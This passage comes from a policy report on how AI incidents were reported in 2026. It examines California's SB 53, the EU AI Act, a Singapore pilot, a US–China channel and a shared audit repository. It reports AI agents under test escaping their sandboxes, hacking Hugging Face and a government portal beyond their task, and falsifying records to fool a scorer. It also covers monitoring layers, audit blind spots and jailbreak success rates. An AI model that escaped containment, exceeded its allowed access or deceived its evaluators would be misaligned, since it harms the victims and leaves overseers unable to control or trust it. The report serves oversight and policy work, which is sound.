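On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The breach caused none of the harms the law lists, so only the law's category for dangerous deception of the developer could apply.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, check the breach against each condition of that category. They think the exception for evaluations arguably did not apply, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not whether they would attack a real company.

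They were less sure about deception, because when they wrote in July nobody had published evidence that the agents tried to hide their actions. METR's findings on falsified records have since made that condition easier to meet, though a lawyer could argue that the agents wanted to fool a scorer, not OpenAI's monitoring. The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the law, this refers to disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage, and a break-in with little financial harm falls far short of that.

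Snow's answer was therefore a reasonable reading of the law, but he gave it 16 days before METR's report came out. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible as a general rule, but less convincing for a case in which hundreds of a developer's agents attacked another company without anyone at the developer noticing. Arnold and Llerena point out that the law is circular, because officials often need a report's information to judge whether a model was deceptive or the risk had increased, but the developer has to answer those questions before it knows whether to file one.

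A duty to report would not have made the news public any sooner. OpenAI identified the breach as its own on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. The report could have contained little more than a date and a short summary, and it would have stayed confidential. The Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first report on the incidents it receives until 2027, according to CalMatters (2025).

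State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. An audit might have examined how OpenAI responded to alarms from its test systems, but an annual one could easily have taken place before the warnings began in May.

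California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the case that could cover the questions METR had agreed not to examine. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Why the European Commission received one

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both notified the European Commission of their incidents before making them public, as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports. OpenAI therefore did so within about a day of identifying its role, well inside the five days that the Code of Practice allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Both companies had signed the Code.

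It is doubtful whether the AI Act itself required the report. Fischer and Presta note that the breach did not clearly cause any of the serious harms in the Act's definition. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that it never released. The exemption would not cover the second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, if it was already on the European market.

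A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* offered a broader interpretation. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. According to the article, this reading is likely to lead to legal disputes. It would also prevent officials from asking about an unsafe test until the model had escaped.

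The notification did at least lead to formal information requests. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office asked leading developers about security, external evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. Developers can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers, and the office can then evaluate a model itself.

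Accounts of what happened next differ. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 9 November Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, mentioned only further questions sent to OpenAI and Anthropic three days earlier, and said the Commission could still open investigations.

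Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

Outsiders have limited ways to fill that gap. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people who work with a developer, and another for companies that build products on its models. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. A hacked company that neither worked with the developer nor built on its models would have no obvious channel to use.

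### Which proposals would have shortened the delays

In a September brief for GovAI, Zaheed Kara argues that existing rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent investigators examine them or that the industry learns from them. GovAI notes that the public heard about the recent cases from independent researchers, AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators. The EU does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons among developers. The next table compares the brief's seven recommendations, two of them combined, with the year's cases.

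| Recommendation | Case where it would have helped | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Report near misses, and incidents in training, testing and internal use | Hugging Face | A warning to officials before the attack |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | Hugging Face, German wiki | Victims could contact the developer sooner |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic | Old breaches can still be found in the records |
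| Protect developers that report early and candidly | Medicare | Less reason to finish an internal inquiry first |
| Require independent investigations | Hugging Face | No earlier notice, but an account of what OpenAI knew |
| Require plans to fix failures, and share the lessons | Anthropic | Other developers check their own tests sooner |

Reporting near misses could have made the biggest difference at Hugging Face. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal server. If a law had required developers to report such events within 72 hours, OpenAI's report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in began. A 15-day deadline, like California's, would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. Under either deadline, a report on the internet access that a team had noticed around 26 May would have been due well before the attack.

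An early report might not have stopped anything, because officials would have had to read it, understand it and intervene within days. Somebody at OpenAI would also have had to recognise the event as reportable, and the company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. With a legal list of reportable events, staff would not have had to make that judgement.

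Better tracing would have saved Hugging Face up to a week, since the intrusion ended on 13 July and OpenAI's message came on 20 July. It might have saved months in the wiki case. But the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion used other people's credentials, so a label that an agent could drop or that depended on its login would have helped little. Developers would need to record their agents' outside connections so that they could match them against a victim's logs.

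Anthropic's review supports two of the recommendations. The company could find breaches it had missed months earlier only because it still had the records, and it probably searched them because OpenAI had published its own case. GovAI's list has no separate duty to search old test records routinely, though such a duty might have shortened Anthropic's delay more than anything in the table.

The Medicare case calls for a simpler remedy, which is to report sooner. OpenAI has apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a short notice first when a full report would interfere with the response to an incident. Legal protection for early reports would make that notice less risky, but a company that has broken into a government website should probably have to tell that government even without such protection.

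Independent investigations could help answer the questions that remain open about the Hugging Face incident, especially why OpenAI restarted its tests. An investigator with legal powers could have set its own dates and asked to see the company's internal messages. Such investigations would not shorten the time before the public first hears of an incident.

### How well voluntary disclosure worked

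The companies can fairly say they often did more than the law clearly required. OpenAI told the Commission and the public about its role in the Hugging Face breach within about a day of identifying it. It then published a detailed report that included its own mistakes, and gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted records. METR calls this an excellent precedent. Anthropic disclosed breaches it had found by searching its own records. OpenAI also says the industry has no established standard for disclosing this kind of behaviour, according to PYMNTS, which cites Reuters. The lack of a standard would explain some of the inconsistency without bad faith.

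The Hugging Face disclosure is weaker evidence for voluntary reporting than it looks. The victim had already announced the attack and gone to the police, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep its part secret for long. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Arnold and Llerena add that under a voluntary system, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that say little. Requiring all companies to report would remove some of that disadvantage.

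Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, see the incidents mainly as engineering failures. Anthropic's three breaches fit this description well. A configuration error left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models got into systems that had weak passwords or required no login. Ordinary security practice would probably have prevented all three breaches.

Poor practice only partly explains the Hugging Face case. OpenAI could have avoided giving many agents the same credentials and restarting testing two days after finding a serious compromise. But the agents also found previously unknown software flaws, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. OpenAI concluded that alignment, meaning whether models act as their developers intend, had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by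 one of METR's investigators, calls the case a major warning shot that might be the last.

The disagreement affects what an investigation should cover. If the cause was poor security, a cybersecurity agency could examine the network and the company's response and recommend repairs. If training taught the agents to cheat and cooperate, repairing the network would not fix the cause, and investigators would need the training records from May that METR did not get to examine.

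## How incident information could pass between countries

Australia learned from an email to a public inbox that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI had no agreed address or standard form for reporting it. To be useful abroad, such information has to pass from the company to a national authority, then to other governments and developers, and eventually to the public. Each recipient needs different details, and at each step someone has a reason to remove some of them.

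### The path of a report

| Step | Who decides | What is likely to come out | How long it may take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company to national authority | The company, within any legal duty to report | Personal data and details the company considers secret | From 24 hours to 15 days after the company knows, under the main existing laws |
| Authority to other governments | The authority, within its confidentiality rules | Trade secrets, personal data, intelligence | No common deadline; an alert would need to arrive within hours |
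| To other developers | The company, or the authority that holds the report | The victim's name, the model's design, flaws that nobody has repaired | Hours for a live threat, weeks for a lesson |
| To the public | The company, the authority and sometimes the victim | Anything that would help an attacker | From a day to several months in the cases of 2026 |

The first delay comes before the company reports an incident. OpenAI has promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore immediately once it is confident that an incident has occurred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. It set no deadline, and Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. Without a deadline, the promise is weak because OpenAI decides when it is confident. It identified the Australian breach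 in August, during a review of 50 petabytes of data, but did not tell the government until September.

Singapore wants incident information much sooner. Its coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said on 13 October that governments need to know "in real time". Singapore and other countries had raised this with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, according to *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). Shanmugam said the companies were generally cooperative but called the talks "a work in progress".

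At the second step, the authority may not be legally able to send a report abroad. Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information only with non-EU regulators with whom they have a confidentiality arrangement. California's law does not include foreign governments in its list of bodies that can receive incident reports. If a developer told California that its agent had entered a server in Norway, Norway might have to rely on the developer to tell it. An authority may also prefer to withhold a report, for example to protect a domestic company or to keep secret a weakness that its own intelligence service uses.

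Publication has so far depended mainly on the companies. In its continuing review of old tests, OpenAI lets affected organisations choose whether to be named, and publishes a general account if they are not. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six reports. The company still chooses which cases to publish.

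### Sharing between companies

Developers can also warn one another directly, as the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to do in March 2025. Private exchange suits technical warnings because engineers who are warned of a jailbreak can test it on their own model that day, without waiting for an official to understand it.

All six companies that signed the agreement were American, so it did nothing for developers elsewhere. Deployers and the public also cannot see what is shared under it. The Forum's objection to linking such exchanges to legal reporting duties has some merit. As a compromise, the Forum could send authorities a version of each serious warning that omits the name of the company that raised it. Officials would learn about the fault but could not ask the company about it.

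As far as outsiders can tell, publication spread more information about incidents than private exchange did in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed their own cases after OpenAI made public its role in the Hugging Face breach.

Lehane compared the rules he wants for AI incidents with those for software vulnerabilities. Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker privately and allow time, often 90 days, to fix it before they publish. This approach would work for a jailbreak, but an organisation with someone else's agent in its network needs to know at once.

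### Alerts and later reports

Lehane said that some governments want a company to analyze an incident deeply before contacting them, while others want to know as soon as the company does. A company could satisfy both by sending an urgent alert and a later report. The alert would let recipients stop an agent that is still running or search their own systems for it. The report would explain the cause so that others could look for the same fault.

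The alert and the later report need different redactions. The alert has to include sensitive details, such as the network addresses an agent used, so that recipients can search their logs for them, and it goes only to a small group. The later report can leave out most of these details and go to many more readers.

Suppose an agent running on the invented model Tarn (identifier A-0412) enters a hospital's server in country C, and the developer in country A notices on 3 May.

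| Field | Alert, 3 May | Later report, 10 July |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A-0412, version 2 | The same, with the tools and permissions the agent had |
| Category | Unauthorised access by an agent | The same; main cause, an open connection in a test network |
| Severity | High (provisional) | Moderate; the agent copied no patient files |
| Dates | Detected 3 May; began about 1 May (estimated) | Began 29 April; access ended 3 May; repair finished 20 May |
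| Places affected | Country C; others unknown | Countries C and D |
| Action for recipients | Search logs for the listed addresses | Check test networks for the same connection |
| Who may see it | Authorities and affected organisations | Anyone, without the hospital's name or the addresses |

The alert was wrong about the start date, the severity and the number of countries, but it was still useful. Companies will send alerts like this only if officials accept that early details change.

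### A common format

The most developed attempt at an international format is the common reporting framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It was published in 2025, has 29 criteria and is meant as a global benchmark. Sidhu and colleagues compare it with the European Commission's reporting template and a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). All three cover the same broad subjects, but in ways that would make the answers hard to combine.

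Even dates can be ambiguous, because the Commission asks for an incident's start, end and detection dates without defining them. The Tarn incident could have ended on 3 May, when the agent lost access, or on 20 May, when engineers finished the repair. The reporter could mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, as the alert above does.

The frameworks also identify AI systems differently. The Commission asks for an EU database number, a serial or batch number and the software version. CSET asks for technical documentation, while the OECD focuses more on how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether several systems interacted. An EU database number would be of little use to an official in Singapore if the product was never registered there. An identifier recognised by several countries would solve this, but somebody would have to issue it.

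The Commission first asks open questions about what caused an incident and leaves the definitive answer to the final report. The OECD and CSET ask for more analysis of causes from the outset. The OECD's form, for instance, separates direct causes from contributing factors and offers categories such as human error, intentional misuse and overreliance on the system. The Commission's approach is better suited to an alert, and the OECD's to a later report, because fixed categories make it possible to count similar cases across countries.

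The Commission's and the OECD's questions about who was affected also differ. The Commission's focus on users, while the OECD's cover groups such as children, businesses and trade unions. The hospital in the Tarn case might not be a user, since it could have been attacked by an agent it had never bought.

Countries could tolerate several ways of classifying incidents. One system might sort them by cause and another by harm, and Sidhu and colleagues think the two can usefully coexist. The AI Incident Database already hosts several classification systems, though editors have not applied any of them to every entry. Differing definitions are a more serious problem because they determine who has to report. The OECD defines an incident as an event that has caused harm, and calls events that could plausibly lead to harm "hazards". An exchange that covered only incidents in this sense would miss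 Tarn's escape in the earlier example, which hurt nobody.

No standard severity scale exists for AI incidents, so one authority may rate an incident "high" while another rates the same incident "moderate". Nuclear regulators use a seven-level scale on which each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. An AI scale would probably need two scores, one for the harm done and one for the harm that was possible. An escaped agent that only opened public web pages might score zero for harm done and high for possible harm.

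Sidhu and colleagues list several problems that a form alone cannot solve. People disagree about whether reports should explain an incident or only identify it for investigation. Some fields, such as the number of people harmed, may be impossible to fill in at first. Categories also go out of date, and changing them makes old and new reports harder to compare. For example, most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of AI methods written before today's language models.

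### Singapore's proposed pilot

The most concrete proposal for an exchange between several countries came from Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, at the online leaders' meeting of 28 October. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that he suggested interested countries and other parties start small. They would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then explore how to collect and exchange it securely. If the trial went well, they could consider a wider framework.

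Participation would be voluntary, and small groups of countries from different regions would develop the tools. Wong argued against starting with an "elaborate new international architecture" and wanted to build on existing work, including the UN's scientific panel and the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities from a forum of researchers, developers and governments.

Wong's main addition to the debate was to treat users as a source of reports. He said that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but that governments and businesses using the models also run into serious failures and near misses. He wanted countries to share these more systematically, even when no law requires a report, while respecting security and commercial sensitivities. A pilot could therefore gather information about American models from the ministries and hospitals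 that use them, even if neither the US government nor the developers took part. However, users would have seen little of the 2026 testing incidents because those began inside the developers. The pilot would need reports from developers or victims for such cases.

On 24 September, Singapore's senior minister of state for digital development, Tan Kiat How, called for agreement on incident reporting and for channels that stay open "even when competition is intense", according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). Singapore also has an agreement with Anthropic that covers technical exchanges on incident response but does not give the country priority access to unreleased models.

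Press accounts of Wong's speech give no participants, start date or host for the pilot, and the Paris Call, twelve days later, did not set up a pilot. Possible members include the countries that have endorsed the Call for Control. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that 11 more had done so since its launch, including France and Switzerland.

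Several authorities could first test the proposed form on two past incidents, the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, by each filling it in from the same evidence. If one called the Medicare breach a serious incident and another called it a near miss, the categories would need more work before anyone relied on them.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China, which stayed out of both declarations, agreed in September on their own channel. After Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI). China's State Council used almost the same sentence, with "AI" in place of "SI", as ChinaTechNews reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

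Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the channel would let the two governments alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

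Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" without giving details, KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Neither report mentions the incident channel. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

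Experts disagree about when the US and China should contact each other about an AI incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in at a Chinese company similar to the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

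Triolo also points out that both governments first need domestic rules that make companies report to them. Neither receives many such reports, because existing American and Chinese reporting rules cover few escapes. Either government could therefore learn of an incident from the newspapers before it had a report to send to the other.

The channel might be most useful for preventing a misunderstanding. A government that finds hundreds of foreign agents in its networks may not be able to tell whether they escaped from a test or are part of an attack. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond. A message that the agents escaped by accident would help only if the recipient believed it.

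Regular contact might build some of that trust. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a narrow, voluntary channel for technical information, which the two sides would use routinely as well as in emergencies. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue that draws on the two countries' agreement for talks on military safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024, so an alert line would be safer if it did not depend on the meetings continuing.

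### Aviation, nuclear accidents and disease

Three international systems already oblige states to tell others about dangerous events. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention covers aircraft accidents, the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers radioactive releases, and the International Health Regulations cover outbreaks.

| | Aviation | Nuclear accidents | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
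| Trigger | An accident, or an incident in which one was highly probable | A release that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | An event that may become an international health emergency |
| Recipients | The states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft; for larger aircraft, also the UN's aviation agency | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | The World Health Organization (WHO) |
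| First notice | "With a minimum of delay" | "Forthwith" | Within 24 hours of assessing the event |
| Later information | Preliminary report in 30 days; final report within a year if possible | Updates as the situation develops | Continuing updates |

Aviation, which Wong uses as a model, is the best example of incident reporting designed for learning. Its binding rules cover near misses, and the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. States have little to gain from hiding a crash, since it is usually visible and their airlines need access to foreign airports. Confidential schemes like the one NASA runs collect smaller warning signs that no foreign government would notice.

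Sharing information does not ensure that anyone acts on it. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Within a month, American regulators had warned airlines about the danger and Indonesian investigators had published a preliminary report. The model stayed in service, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

AI has no equivalent of the flight recorder, which stores the same kinds of data regardless of who built the aircraft. It also lacks aviation's rule about which countries investigate. Under that rule, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare breach, and the United States, where the developer is based, would have had a right to take part.

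States probably report nuclear accidents more because they expect to be discovered than because the convention requires it. Workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl two days after the explosion, before the Soviet Union had announced it. Governments adopted the convention five months later, and the United States and China both joined, but it has no penalty for failing to report. When monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in 2017, no state reported an accident. Later studies pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its plant there was the source. States can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and they would probably want the same exception for military AI.

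Unlike a nuclear accident, an escaped AI agent leaves no fallout that a neighbouring country could measure. The closest substitute is the victim's logs, which may not identify the agent's developer, as the Hugging Face case showed.

Disease reporting is the closest model for urgent alerts, because an outbreak, like a running agent, can spread while officials are still investigating. The health regulations require a report when an event meets at least two of four criteria: its impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A version for AI could replace "travel or trade" with "access to the model". The Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold but would probably have required a report under this test, because it was unusual and could have spread to systems in other countries.

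WHO can also ask a government to verify unofficial information, and the government must reply or at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. This gives states a reason to report before WHO hears from someone else. Even so, WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cases from a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website on 31 December 2019. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January. No international body has a similar right to question a government about an AI incident, and there is no worldwide network of national AI contact points on duty at all hours.

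Countries that report promptly can also suffer for it. South Africa alerted WHO to the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travel from southern Africa. The suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models in June shows that governments can react just as abruptly to a reported weakness in an AI model. Countries that exchange incident reports could agree not to restrict a model in response to an alert from its developer's government unless the evidence showed a danger to their own users.

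## What a shared audit repository would hold and how it could flag unsafe use

The public repository promised in the Paris Call could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results, according to the text released by the Government of the Netherlands. Unlike incident reports, which describe past failures, test results can expose a weakness before anyone exploits it, if the people who use the model hear about it in time.

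Protocols and tools would help a country run its own tests, while assessments and results describe a particular model. Storing the tools publicly could make them less reliable. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model trained on them may score higher than it would on unfamiliar ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers, notes that keeping the questions or answers private reduces this risk.

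The declaration does not say who would run the repository, but its signatories think this network could help make methods and results easier to compare and obtain. The network's members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Housing the repository with the network would link it to the United States, which did not sign the Paris Call. But the network has so far worked more on testing methods than on publishing findings about models.

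Public collections of test results already exist. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that anyone can contribute to, which held more than 200,000 results by May 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is closer to what the Paris Call describes, because it covers safety tests and gives each model its own report. In one of its tests, single attempts to jailbreak models into helping with chemical weapons got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time.

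These collections contain only what somebody chose to test and publish. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common way to display results, points out that developers report inconsistent sets of tests. A reader therefore can't tell whether a missing result means that the test went badly or that nobody ran it. A shared repository could list the same tests for every registered model and show which ones have no reported result.

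### A usable entry

A benchmark score means little unless the reader knows how the tester got it. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, which scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on the same benchmark. The testers had used different harnesses, the software that puts questions to a model and marks the answers. A rule for models scoring above 60 would have covered this model with one harness but not with the other.

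Batzner and colleagues found test results in 31 different formats. They propose a common record of who ran the test, whether the tester was the developer or an independent party, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the score measures. Nobody can alter a record once the repository has accepted it, so errors lead to a visible correction or retraction. In a repository shared by governments, this would stop a developer from persuading the host to quietly change an embarrassing result. The researchers also supply software that converts results from three common test harnesses, including Inspect from Britain's AI Security Institute.

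Their format accepts incomplete records, which is sensible for collecting old results, but a repository whose entries can trigger warnings would need a stricter one. The table shows what a full entry could look like for the invented model Tarn, using the September test from the first section.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | A-0412, version 1 |
| Tester | AI safety institute of country B, independent of the developer |
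| Access | Queries through the developer's servers; no access to the weights |
| Method | 50 runs in a sealed practice network, with the same tools each time |
| Safeguards active | None; the developer switched them off for the test |
| Result | The model got out in 4 runs, or 8% (95% confidence interval: about 3% to 19%) |
| Date of test | 14–18 September |
| Expiry | 18 March, or earlier if the model, its tools or its safeguards change |
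| Restricted material | Prompts, settings and full records of the runs |

The interval matters because 50 runs are not many. If version 2 escapes in one run of 50, its interval extends from below 1% to about 10%. The two intervals overlap, so the institute cannot yet say that version 2 is safer. Even if the model never escapes in 50 runs, the true escape rate could be close to 6%. An entry that records only "no escape found" would leave out this uncertainty.

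A shared format makes differences between tests visible but does not remove them. Under the network's guide, testers should always score answers in the same way but may use different prompts. A prompt that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is, so testers have to try several to find the best a model can do. Two institutes with identical scoring could then get different results because one put more effort into its prompts, so each entry should record that effort. Readers should be wary of using different institutes' entries to rank models. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that comparisons of jailbreak success rates often compare unlike things.

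*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should release the result for each question as well as the total score. Another institute could then check whether two scores differ because of the models or the marking. For tests of dangerous skills, these details would have to stay out of public view.

The expiry field exists because models change after testing. Even without retraining, a new tool or a relaxed filter can make a model riskier. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Somebody still has to notice the change, and often only the developer can. As one remedy, they describe a statistical "signature" of the model's behaviour, which auditors can use to check that customers are getting the model they examined.

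### Public and restricted tiers

If an institute published the exact wording that makes Tarn ignore its safeguards, anyone could copy it, but other institutes could not check the finding if it published nothing. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agreed in 2025 that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, but left open what testers should share when a method could expose dangerous capabilities. The benefit of such entries to attackers is uncertain, since people already trade jailbreaks online. Attackers would probably gain most from an attack that exploits an unfixed flaw in a new model.

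Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for safety claims in papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Authors would normally release everything needed to repeat a test. If release were dangerous, approved reviewers would examine the material in confidence, and the public would get a summary explaining the redactions. If even confidential review were impossible, authors could still mention the result, but they could not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

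The last rule would suit a shared repository. A developer could enter a claim without showing anyone its evidence, but the repository would mark the claim as unreviewed. Otherwise companies could use the repository to make their own assurances look official. Reviewers would also need the power to move entries between tiers, because a developer might call a result dangerous when it is only embarrassing.

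Disclosure is currently poor. Developers scored an average of 40 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Vishwarupe and colleagues cite. They find that other researchers could not reproduce the safety claims for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, even though it was a relatively open case, with a technical report, a risk assessment and outside evaluations. Key parts of the risk report remained redacted.

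As with confidential registrations and incident reports, governments with access to the restricted tier could leak its contents or keep a weakness for their own use. Most readers therefore need only a warning, not the details of the attack. Better technology might also reduce how much developers and testers have to reveal to each other. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested secure hardware that protects both the developer's model and the tester's questions during an evaluation, though only on small systems that no customer uses.

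### What audits would add

Most early entries would come from evaluations, but audits could add evidence about the company behind the model. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can still mislead people about the danger. For example, a company might offer a well-guarded public chatbot while running a more capable version internally with fewer limits. An audit of released products alone would have missed the 2026 incidents, because they happened during testing.

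They propose four levels of assurance, each with more access and more time than the one before. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on and off; some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
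| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to model internals, samples of logs, records of past incidents, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, records and staff, with continuous monitoring | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or hardware |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also checks of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

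Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible. An audit entry should therefore state its level next to its conclusion. At the first level, auditors might report that in three weeks of queries they found no sign that the model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Without the words "in three weeks of queries", the entry would sound far more reassuring than the work justifies.

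The biggest doubt about audits is that developers usually choose and pay the auditors. An auditor that depends on a few large clients has a reason to go easy on them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry. At the third level, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies.

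There is good evidence from another field that it matters who pays the auditor. In an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a plant met its pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment alone contributed. AI also has far fewer qualified auditors to assign. A repository could at least show who chose the auditor and who paid, so that readers can take both into account.

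The White House accord of 29 September, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, could soon produce more audits. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees both sets of reports. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not specify what an auditor must test.

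CNA (2026) reports that on 3 December the administration and the companies set dates for these steps. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they will "aim" to have the board committee review compliance. The 31 December deadline is for hiring the auditor, so audit findings will take longer.

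None of these milestones requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in the Paris Call to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings, but the other companies might keep their audit results internal.

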